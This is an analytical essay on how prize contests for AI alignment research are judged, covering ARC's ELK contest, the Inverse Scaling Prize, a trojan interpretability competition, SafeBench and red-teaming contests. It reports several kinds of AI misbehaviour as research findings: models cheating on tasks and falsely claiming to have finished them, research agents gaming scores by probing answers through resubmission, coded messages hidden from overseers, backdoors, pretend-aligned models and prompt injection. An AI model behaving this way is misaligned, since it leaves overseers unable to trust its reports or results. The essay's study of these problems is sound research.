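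Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, combined all three approaches in a contest for essays on new causes to support. It paid $25,000 for first place, $15,000 to each of three runners-up, $500 to each of 20 honourable mentions and $200 for any entry made in good faith. One team that received an honourable mention later calculated that it had earned $2.27 an hour, since two of its members had spent about 220 hours on the entry. They could have written up their existing research in about 20 hours and collected the $200, or $10 an hour.

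A team certain of an honourable mention would also have needed about a 10% chance of winning one of the top four prizes to make the other 200 hours pay $10 an hour as well. Most entrants have no good reason to expect odds that high. The prize structure therefore rewards people who expect to win and people who submit something quick, but offers little to people who would work longer without expecting to win.

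The entrant suggested doubling the honourable mentions to $1,000 and taking $2,500 from each of the top prizes to pay for it. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a top prize that an entrant needs would fall only from 10% to about 9%, so the change would be fairer, but entering would still be nearly as much of a gamble. The contest's manager replied that the small payments were meant to draw out good ideas that people had not fully polished, and thought they had worked reasonably well. Small prizes at regular intervals, like those of the Vesuvius Challenge, may be better for longer projects, since entrants find out early whether it is worth continuing.

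### How to tell new work from old

The same team gave a rare estimate of how much work the contest added. Its members had already been writing their report for another project, and they believed that skipping the contest would have saved about 44 of the 220 hours, or a fifth of the work. The deadline also made them finish sooner. Organisers could ask every entrant for such an estimate, along with dated drafts that would show how complete each essay was when the contest opened.

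The answers could substantially change how we assess a prize. The AI Alignment Prize paid about $3,500 per award. If half of the 17 winning entries were new work, each new piece cost about $7,000. If Garrabrant's and Kosoy's essays were the only new work, each cost about $30,000, and a part-time grant might have been cheaper. Neither figure includes the organisers' time or any new work by people who didn't win.

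One participant proposed surveying all the applicants. Ideally, organisers would survey them twice. At registration, they would ask what people planned to work on over the next six months and for how many hours. A year later, they would ask everyone who registered what they had done, including those who never submitted. Someone other than the judges should collect the answers, and entrants should know that their answers cannot affect the prizes. Otherwise Christiano's objection applies, and entrants will tend to exaggerate how much the contest changed what they did.

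Surveys still depend on people's guesses about what they would have done. A sponsor with several suitable problems could avoid this by announcing contests on them in random order and counting the work that appears on each, much as the agricultural society's timetable allowed. The count should continue for some months after each deadline, because a drop then would mean that people had only done planned work sooner. The sponsor could also send a personal invitation to a random half of a list of possible entrants. But if 20% of them would have written something anyway and the invitation raised this to 30%, the sponsor would need about 290 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A contest with 40 entries is far too small for this, so it has to rely on interviews.

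Effects on careers take longer to measure. Luck largely decides between entries that are almost tied, so organisers could compare narrow winners with narrow losers and check three years later how many in each group still work on the problem. This would show what winning does for a newcomer, but not the effect of the contest itself, since the narrow losers also entered and some may have stayed in the field because of it.

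## What competitions on alignment problems have produced

The AI Alignment Prize accepted almost any idea about alignment, and its organisers judged the essays mostly by their own opinion. Later contests have mostly been narrower, so that other people can check at least part of the basis for judging. ARC paid for ideas that survived every objection it had published. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize tested entries on language models of many sizes. In a contest for tools that explain neural networks, the organisers planted faults in a network and counted how many people could find them with an entrant's tool. More recently, SafeBench paid for new safety tests, and OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge paid for finding faults in a newly released model.

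| Contest | Entries | What others can check | What judges still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | Whether a described case breaks the proposal | Whether the case is new and reasonable |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | Whether larger models do worse | Whether it matters |
| Network interpretability, 2024 | 5 | Whether people find a planted fault | Very little |
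| SafeBench, 2025 | Nearly 100 | Whether the test runs and gives clear scores | Whether better scores would make AI safer |
| gpt-oss red-teaming, 2025 | Over 600 | Whether the fault occurs again | Whether it is new and serious |

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest about an AI system that has information its users can't see. Suppose a camera films a diamond in a vault, and a model called the predictor has learned to forecast the video. A thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen with a picture of it. The predictor may well represent the theft in its internal calculations, since it has to track what is in the room to forecast the video, but its forecast just shows a diamond. ARC wants to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

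People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when people most need the truth. ARC also assumes that the human simulator may be much simpler and faster than the direct translator, so training will tend to produce it unless the method prevents this.

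One popular idea starts from two situations that produce the same video, although the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, but a direct translator doesn't. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the predictor's internal state changes. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the internal state as a random number to choose among stories that fit the video, so its answers vary a great deal without revealing anything. ARC had already published this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind received only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

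Other entrants wanted the reporter's answers to be useful as well as varied. Another AI would use the answers to do some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would be rewarded if that AI succeeded. Random answers would be little help, but the reporter could send information in code, through its choice of words or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. ARC believed such codes would nearly always be available, and again gave only honourable mentions.

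Some proposals blocked these simple codes by limiting the reporter to a few answers and requiring all its answers to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could hide a code in facts that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Entrants could rule out irrelevant questions, but the video also leaves some relevant facts unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera. ARC admitted that such a code might not be practical, and that it had needed a substantial new assumption to break these proposals. It therefore awarded the proposals prizes starting at $5,000.

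The difference between $1,000 and $5,000 depended on whether an assumption was substantial, and reasonable people can disagree about that. For another family of proposals, ARC found a counterexample that was technically different from a published one but had the same structure, and it was unsure whether the proposals deserved a prize. This kind of judging still involves opinion, but on a much narrower question than whether an idea is good.

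In total, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. Nobody won the maximum of $50,000, which ARC had reserved for ideas it had not yet considered. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches its researchers had already thought of. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

ARC's summary describes 16 kinds of approach, which cover about 90% of the submissions. If all proposals of one kind succeeded or failed together, ARC would have had about 16 independent attempts instead of 197. In the earlier model of a contest, the best of 16 is expected to be 1.77 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.74 for the best of 197. This overstates the loss, because details mattered enough that proposals that blocked simple codes won prizes when their predecessors hadn't. The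 convergence was also mildly reassuring for ARC, because it suggested that its researchers had not missed an obvious approach. Still, a much smaller contest might have taught them nearly as much.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it paid $70,000 for the first 30 proposals, or about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that sum, the other 167 earned about $1,200 each. Later entries may have been worse, but the standard had probably also risen, because ARC could publish a new counterexample during the contest that every later entry had to overcome. A proposal that would have won a prize in January might therefore have earned nothing in February. This disadvantaged slower entrants, but it kept ARC from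 paying repeatedly for the same idea.

ARC gave reasons for its decisions, so entrants could find mistakes. In the discussion below the results, one entrant objected that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their fifth proposal. An ARC judge answered with a different counterexample, but realised after several long messages that they had been discussing another of the entrant's submissions. The judge agreed that the fifth proposal looked more promising than those that hidden codes could defeat, and sketched a new counterexample that was not yet formal. The entrant posted an objection and later withdrew it. If ARC had given the proposal only a score, the mix-up would probably have gone unnoticed. But such exchanges take a long time, and ARC had already announced that it didn't plan to correct its mistakes.

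A more basic objection is to the worst-case standard. One commenter argued that no method can work for every possible model, and that ARC's demand for one excluded the most promising solutions, which rely on giving the model a particular structure. Under counterexample judging, a single imagined case can defeat a proposal that would work in nearly every real system. A proposal with no known counterexample can also fail in real systems. One entrant who won $10,000 had found no very convincing counterexample to their own method but was unsure how promising it was in practice. Entrants didn't have to run an experiment, so the contest produced little evidence about either possibility.

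Mark Xu of ARC wrote in the same discussion that the team had spent about nine months on the problem and had mostly ruled out a simple trick. He thought the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case was perhaps one in three. None of the winning proposals solved it, and ARC kept working on roughly the same problem afterwards.

The contest may have done more to bring people into the field, which was one of ARC's main aims. ARC would have paid $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker rather than a machine-learning researcher, if he had not been on its board, so people outside machine learning could evidently learn to make useful proposals. The largest first-round prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Durner mentions a talk by Samuel Marks, presumably the same person, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. By then Marks was an AI safety researcher at Anthropic.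 But he might have gone into the field anyway, and one career is little evidence of what happened to the other entrants.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models do better than smaller ones at most tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for important tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks may reveal a conflict between predicting text, which developers train models to do, and doing what people want. In Memo Trap, a winning entry, a model must end a well-known saying with an unusual word. Larger models have learned the saying more thoroughly and are more likely to give the usual ending.

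*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the judging worked. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, a chart of how GPT-3 models of several sizes performed, and an argument for why the task mattered. Reviewers had a rubric with six criteria and a written standard for each level of award.

Three of the criteria depended largely on measurement: how steadily performance fell as models grew, whether it fell across different families of models, and whether it still fell when someone rebuilt the task from its description. The other three were importance, novelty and how well the examples covered the task. The grand prize required performance to fall in every family tested, which software could establish, and a "very convincing" argument for the task's importance, which required human judgment.

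An entrant with access to GPT-3 could have kept only the questions that its larger versions happened to get wrong, so the organisers also ran entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. After the first round, entrants received their results on the private models and could submit an improved version. This weakened the protection slightly, but entrants could overfit much less from one set of results than companies could from the repeated private tests they ran on Chatbot Arena.

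The organisers also had to check the answers, because anyone could make larger models appear worse by swapping the labels on simple true-or-false questions. Crowd workers with internet access answered a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task, and they agreed with the entrants' answers 98 to 100% of the time. This check was cheap and reliable because the workers only had to decide whether "dog" or "pigeon" was the right answer, not whether a task was profound.

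The judging still missed a flaw in a winning task about logic. Models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from two statements, and the correct answer was "yes" every time. A model that tends to answer "no" to such questions gets them all wrong, however well it reasons. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains why most models scored close to 100% or 0%. The crowd workers had agreed with 98.8% of the labels, but checking answers one at a time can't reveal an imbalance, so judges also need to look at the whole set.

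The first round brought 50 submissions and four winners, and the second brought 49 submissions and seven winners. Feedback between the rounds may have helped, although the difference could easily be chance. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, one more than they had planned, but no second prizes and no grand prize, so they paid out $55,000 of the $250,000. Many entries showed that larger models did worse on a task but did not make a strong enough case that the failure would have serious consequences in the real world.

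The trends often didn't hold in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. When the researchers put a single worked example in front of each question, performance on the four declining tasks either turned upwards in the largest models or was roughly flat.

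A winning task with negated questions suggests why this happens. A model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format and guesses. A medium-sized one associates beagles with dogs but ignores the "not", so it chooses wrongly. A large enough model takes the "not" into account and chooses correctly. Wei and colleagues propose this kind of explanation for the prize tasks in general, though they call it speculative.

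The reversals don't mean larger models had mastered the tasks. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the tasks that Wei and colleagues count as reversals, including Memo Trap and the negated-question task, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released after the contest, was nearly perfect on the logic task but did worse than chance on Memo Trap.

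The private models protected against overfitting to GPT-3, but they were not much larger than the models entrants could use, so they couldn't show whether a trend would continue. The selection of winners probably made this worse. If organisers choose tasks on which performance falls all the way to the largest model available, some of those tasks will be ones where performance is about to start improving with size. A contest about trends should therefore keep some money back until a much larger model exists, which in this case would have been a short wait.

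The prize still advanced the subject. Its tasks helped researchers discover that these trends can reverse, which makes it harder to predict a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one's. This finding is arguably more important for safety than any single task, but the judges could not have rewarded it because nobody knew of it when they chose the winners.

The reviewers may also have undervalued Prompt Injection, an entry that tested whether a model would ignore instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to repeat or capitalise. Models improved at this up to a certain size and then got worse, and PaLM continued to get worse. McKenzie and colleagues recognised that this could be a major security problem, but the entry won the same $5,000 as a task about repetitive algebra. A test of such attacks later won $50,000 in SafeBench, and the security firm Gray Swan held a large public competition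 on them. The reviewers judged the entry's importance in 2022, before many people were using AI agents that read untrusted text.

### Testing explanations on people

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. An explanation can look convincing and be wrong, so asking judges whether they like it is risky. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) instead measured whether explanations helped people discover something the organisers already knew.

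The organisers of one competition planted 16 faults, known as trojans, in a convolutional neural network, a type of network that recognises images. Each trojan can make the network misclassify an image that contains a certain trigger. One made it label about 31% of pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Entrants had to produce ten images or captions for each of 12 trojans. For each test, 100 crowd workers looked at this material and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time, and the best method in an earlier study had reached 49%.

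The crowd workers acted as test subjects and were not asked for their opinion of the images, so entrants gained nothing from images that were merely attractive or sophisticated. With 100 people, the success rate for a single trojan has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to separate good methods from bad ones, but not to rank methods with similar success rates.

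The 12 triggers were public, which weakens this test. An entrant who knows the answer is a fork can keep adjusting a method until its images look like forks. The organisers therefore kept the triggers of the other four trojans secret and asked entrants to identify them by any means. The entrants' answers show whether a method works when its user doesn't know what to look for.

| Entry | Secret triggers identified, out of 4 |
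|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 |
| Nicolson | 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 |
| Moore and colleagues | 3 |
| Nguyen | 1 |

The entry by Yun and colleagues also beat the 49% record, so knowing the answers does not fully explain its success with the public trojans. The organisers still had to use a little judgement, though the decision was easy. They accepted "flowerpot" for a potted plant but not "Christmas tree".

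The contest attracted only five entries but produced several new methods. The record-breaking entry improved a method from the organisers' earlier work, and the entry that found only one secret trigger used another of their methods unchanged. For a contest with a good test, the organisers' expertise can help, because entrants can start from their published tools. That expertise can also narrow the range of approaches, although the other three entries worked quite differently.

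Casper and colleagues note that each method had merits the contest didn't measure. Nicolson's, for example, can quickly test how sensitive a network is to any concept a user can put into words. They also report that, in the earlier study and the contest combined, researchers found ways to help people identify every trigger that was an object or a small patch, but not the ones that changed an image's overall style, such as by giving it the texture of jelly beans. This result is more useful than a ranking because researchers can use it to decide what to work on next.

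It is less clear how well the results apply to real faults. A trojan has one definite, planted trigger, whereas a network's own mistakes may have many overlapping causes. Casper and colleagues describe the test as a basic sanity check. A method that can't find a planted fault probably won't find a natural one, but a method that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. To apply the same design to dishonesty in a language model, researchers would first have to build a model that is dishonest in a known way, then argue that it resembles the models people worry about.

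### Prizes for new benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a contest for benchmarks, with money from Schmidt Sciences. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers can run on any model. Such a contest is attractive because people have to judge a benchmark only once. If the panel chooses a good one, software can then score every model tested on it.

The Center for AI Safety held a competition for benchmarks on how well models withstand attacks, how well people can monitor them, how well they are aligned, and how AI can be applied to safety. According to the center, submissions closed on 25 February 2025 and the winners were due two months later. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly a hundred entries. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily researchers could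 evaluate the results. They awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

The organisers paid out the full $250,000, unlike those of the Inverse Scaling Prize. An entrant who distrusted the judges' taste could at least expect someone to be paid. But under this arrangement, an award shows only that a benchmark was among the best eight submitted. The judges' second question, whether progress on a benchmark would do good, was also particularly hard, because they had to predict how developers would use the benchmark and whether a model could score well without being safer.

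The first prizes went to Cybench, AgentDojo and BackdoorLLM. Cybench has 40 professional-level cybersecurity exercises, and AgentDojo has 97 realistic tasks in which an AI agent must work with untrusted data. BackdoorLLM tests language models for hidden faults similar to the trojans in Casper and colleagues' network. All three measure fairly concrete things, such as whether a model solves an exercise or follows an instruction it should ignore.

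Poser, the benchmark closest to the central worries about alignment, won a second prize. It contains 324 pairs of language models. In each pair, one model behaves well consistently and the other only pretends to, and researchers must tell them apart from their internal workings. Like the planted trojans, this gives a human-judged question a known answer. It also has the same weakness, since a model trained to pretend may differ from one that learned to do so by itself. Another second prize went to a set of more than 13,000 questions that test whether models understand their own situation, such as whether they can recognise their own writing.

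The best evidence that the judges chose well is that other people were using some of the winners. Before the Center for AI Safety announced the results, government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain and the company Anthropic had used Cybench to test advanced models. These organisations have good reason to avoid a useless test, and they chose this one independently of the prize.

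For the same reason, we can't credit the prize with much of that use. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* reports that a student fellow built Cybench with a team of computer science students at two established Stanford research centres, guided by well-known professors. The company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich built AgentDojo together, released it in 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS that year. These teams had academic reasons to build a benchmark whether or not they could win $50,000 for it. The prize may have encouraged some of the less prominent entries, but we can't tell that from a list of winners.

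SafeBench therefore seems to have worked mainly as a recognition prize, even though the organisers announced the money in advance. Such a prize can still be useful, because developers can't study every benchmark. We would learn more about whether prizes cause new work from a contest for benchmarks on a topic that nobody has yet managed to test.

### Paying people to find faults

ARC's judges looked for cases in which an entrant's method would fail, whereas in a red-teaming contest the entrants look for cases in which the organiser's system fails. A judge can confirm that a fault exists by reproducing it from the entrant's steps.

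On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download, and announced a $500,000 contest to find faults in the smaller one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. According to the news site Turkmenportal, teams of up to five people had 21 days to submit one entry, and a panel of experts from OpenAI and other leading laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each.

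Because the prizes were equal, the judges did not have to rank entries of similar quality, and allowing only one entry per team limited the number of reports they had to read. Even so, *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich research centre MCML, reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries.

At the rates in the earlier judging budget, having each of 600 entries read three times, for two hours each time, would cost $540,000, more than the prize fund. Durner, who presented his own entry at the closing symposium, writes that the organisers and judges from leading laboratories volunteered their time. OpenAI could attract such people because its models are widely used and the other laboratories face similar problems, but a small nonprofit with an obscure problem probably couldn't attract them.

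Entrants also did a good deal of unpaid work. With ten prizes of $50,000 and about 600 entries, the prize money averaged about $830 per entry. A team whose members spent more than 55 hours between them could expect less than about $15 an hour. Durner himself remarks that the odds of winning were slim. But anyone could download the model and begin, and participants had reasons to enter besides money, because they could show the result to an employer or turn it into a research paper.

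Once a fault is confirmed, judges must still decide whether it deserves a prize. Weedon (2025) explains in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices* that OpenAI wanted "novel" faults that nobody had identified before. To decide whether a fault is novel, a judge has to know a large and fast-growing literature. The fault's severity depends on what people might do with the model. The team behind Durner's favourite entry tested an explanation of why the fault occurred, supplied code with clear steps, and showed that the fault also affected another OpenAI model. Such an explanation is more likely to help with future models than a list of one model's failures.

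OpenAI released the model and opened the contest on the same day, which limited the immediate benefit. People could download the model before entrants had reported any faults, and OpenAI couldn't repair the downloaded copies. The entrants' findings could help developers train and test later models. Fifteen teams presented their work at the symposium, but prizes and talks don't show whether any developer has used it.

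Other recent red-teaming contests have relied more on automation. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a public competition run by Gray Swan in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models. Reading the attempts at one minute each would take more than 4,000 hours, so people could hardly have judged them all. The attempts are also useful partly because there are so many. A government centre within NIST analysed the data with Gray Swan, Britain's AI Security Institute and several laboratories to learn how robust current models are and to improve later security tests, and ten clever attacks picked by a panel would have been less useful for this.

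Amazon ran a tournament in which ten university teams either built automated attackers or tried to make a coding assistant safer. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) explains that Amazon chose this format because fixed tests mostly use single questions, whereas programmers have long conversations with AI assistants, and because human red-teaming can be too expensive to do at scale. The attackers kept producing new test cases during the tournament, so defenders couldn't prepare for a fixed set.

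A defender could still make its assistant safe by having it refuse nearly everything. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon therefore also measured whether the assistants wrote working code and penalised them for refusing too much, using both software tools and human experts to judge them. It also measured the variety of the attacks, which gave attackers a reason not to repeat one successful trick. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and computing credits, and the winners received more. Amazon took on much of the risk that most contests leave to entrants, but at that price it could support only a few teams, and it had to choose them before seeing their work.

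The company Martian announced a $1 million prize for interpretability research, focused on models that write computer code. It complains that much existing work finds correlations instead of causes, does not help engineers, explains only narrow cases and does not extend to the largest models. Martian chose code to make the research easier to judge, since people can test code and trace what it does. If a researcher claims to know why a model makes a certain programming error, others can change the supposed cause and run the program to see whether the error goes away. There is no equally simple test for an explanation of why a model flatters its users or hides its intentions, so a panel may still have to judge those explanations, even if they come from a method that won on code.

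## Which alignment problems a competition can judge

A sharper scan could later show whether the Vesuvius judges were right that they were looking at Greek letters. Judges of alignment research often can't count on a check like this. Developers want to know whether a very capable AI system would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this by giving it the chance.

Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as how honestly a model answers test questions, and then have to decide what the results mean for the system they care about. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but on others people's judgement is systematically wrong.

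Other sciences have the same problem. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Physicists could be wrong about this for decades without serious harm. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

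Contests also judge entries one at a time, while a decision to release a system depends on many research results together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Judges could score each paper fairly and still miss the shared assumption.

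### Is good work easier to recognise than to produce?

Sponsors offer prizes in the hope that judges will recognise an answer they couldn't have produced themselves. This hope is often reasonable. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly check whether it works.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that alignment is like this. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, or to tell a real expert from someone who hides the problems. Wentworth was writing about handing alignment research to AI, but a prize sponsor who doesn't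 understand the problem is in the same position. His most serious point is that ignorant clients don't notice when they have failed, so they can't improve by trying again.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, who funded the AI Alignment Prize, to this question. He believes that close research on almost any object in his house would reveal flaws he missed when he bought it and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers can't see, and the same would be true of contest entrants and their judges.

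One reviewer of the 2023 post replied that people can understand ideas they could not have invented. If they couldn't, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anybody. A commenter on the later post added that buyers don't need a flawless product, only one that improves their lives and doesn't take long to choose. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people can get help with checking. If an AI system points out a possible bug in a program, he can confirm it much more easily than he could have found it himself.

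Leike's example is convincing for reported bugs, but it doesn't show that a program with no reported bugs is safe. The website example has the same limit. Anyone can see that the pages load, but Wentworth writes that he couldn't verify that a contractor's code had no security holes.

Both sides could be right, because judging can be much easier than inventing and still not be reliable enough. Suppose one proposal in 100 would work, and a judge approves 90% of the proposals that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't. The share of approved proposals that would work is

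0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%.

If three such judges must all approve a proposal, the share rises to 88% when their errors are independent but stays at 8.3% when they all make the same mistakes. An organiser should therefore look for different kinds of check, such as an experiment, a proof or a hostile critic, before adding more judges of the same kind.

### Measured, experimental and conceptual work

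In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved, such as how often a model flatters its users. In "normal science", they can run experiments or check the mathematics. For example, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved in other ways. In conceptual work, such as ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge, people can only think about the arguments and debate them.

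This classification depends on the evidence available when someone has to judge the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because other physicists could test its predictions. He also observes that philosophers often agree about which papers are good while disagreeing about which conclusions are true. The judges of a conceptual contest might therefore agree on a winner without knowing whether the winning idea would work.

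Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging how it was produced. To decide whether to trust a physics textbook, a reader can study its claims or look into its authors' reputations and the review process. When a contest removes entrants' names, judges rely on the work alone. Anonymity is fair to outsiders, but it discards evidence that becomes more valuable as the work gets harder to judge.

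Most alignment contests set one of four kinds of problem.

| Problem | What judges can see | When errors show | What a contest can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure in a model | The model failing again | Almost at once | That the failure exists |
| Building a test | Whether the test runs and its answers are right | When models pass it and still misbehave | Whether it is hard to cheat and agrees with other tests |
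| Improving a method on an agreed test | A score on hidden data | When people use the method on other models | Which method scores best |
| Proposing a conceptual solution | An argument | Possibly too late | Which objections the proposal survives |

### Finding failures and building tests

Once judges have reproduced a failure, they can count how often it happens. People don't need a theory of honesty to agree that trying to cheat on a task or falsely claiming to have finished it is a failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures from 2026 for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

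A contest can show that a model is unsafe if someone finds a failure, but finding none is much weaker evidence and can't show that the model is safe. If 3,000 randomly chosen attempts all go well, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day. Entrants' attempts also aren't a random sample of how people will use the model.

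SafeBench's judges had to predict whether better scores on a new test would mean safer models. Organisers could measure this instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents could improve a model's scores on several tests of each kind, and the researchers checked the model on another test that the agents never saw. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to the unseen test.

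A sponsor could apply the same procedure to every submitted test by training a small model to pass it and then checking whether the model behaves better elsewhere. Chen and colleagues limited each training run to about half an hour on one graphics processor, so a sponsor could afford to check a hundred entries. The procedure would expose tests that a model can pass without improving. But it might unfairly reject a test for a new kind of failure, because no other test would exist to compare it with.

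### Improving a method, with AI systems as entrants

Competitions are best suited to improving a method on an agreed test, because software can do most of the judging. AI agents are already good at this kind of alignment research.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgements as a guide. It resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered,

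(student's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score),

where the best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model scores 60%, the best possible score is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could change one answer, resubmit and see from the new score which answer was right. On a mathematics test, the agents noticed that the most common answer to each problem was often correct. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

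The researchers then tried one of the agents' best methods on a commercial Claude model. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original test, but it improved the Claude model's performance by only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that they applied it badly. Still, a contest that ended with the original test would have rewarded a method that nobody had yet made work at full scale.

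Chen and colleagues took more precautions. They scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements on the visible tests, so a method that achieved nothing on one test scored zero overall. A second AI system read the agents' code before each run, and a later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of those 39, the agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The best methods still worked on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

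These agents also beat 28 alignment researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison favours the agents, since they could learn from about 150 scored attempts per problem, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans 20%. But the human figure is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

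The researchers tried to protect the model's general abilities by rejecting any method that clearly lowered its scores on three standard tests, but this precaution was too weak. The tests had so few questions that a method could lose roughly 11 points on one and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, though never by enough to disqualify one. If the training had no real effect on this ability, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. Contest organisers should expect entrants of any kind to sacrifice whatever the rules measure only loosely.

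An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, $100,000 would buy about 25,000 hours of an agent's work or 670 hours of a researcher's. This weakens the case for offering people prizes to raise a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the ability to design tests that agents can't cheat is becoming the scarce skill. In a contest for such tests, judges could use agents to look for shortcuts in each entry.

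### Proposing a solution

Judges of a conceptual proposal have no score to rely on and can't run an experiment in time, so they are in much the position that Wentworth describes. AI entrants make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues expect that models trained to win people's approval will mostly make the mistakes people don't catch. Some mistakes will also be unlike human ones. For example, an AI doing research might put a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could learn from the name that it is being tested. A human reviewer might not think to check the file name. Models from the same developer also tend to share blind spots, so ten entries from them that agree may be little better evidence than one.

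Organisers can at least test how well their judges find flaws. Carlsmith suggests deliberately putting subtle mistakes into conceptual arguments and testing whether people can find them with AI help. If a contest includes 20 proposals with known fatal flaws and the panel catches 14, the panel's true detection rate is probably between 46% and 88%. That range is imprecise, but most sponsors know less than this about their judges. The main limitation is that organisers can only plant flaws they already understand.

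A contest can more safely pay for counterexamples than for solutions. Sponsors can also ask entrants to turn part of an idea into an experiment. Neither a counterexample nor a partial experiment would establish that a proposal works, so a sponsor who offers a prize for "solving" a conceptual problem is promising a judgement that everyone may be unable to make.

### Grants and the Alignment Project

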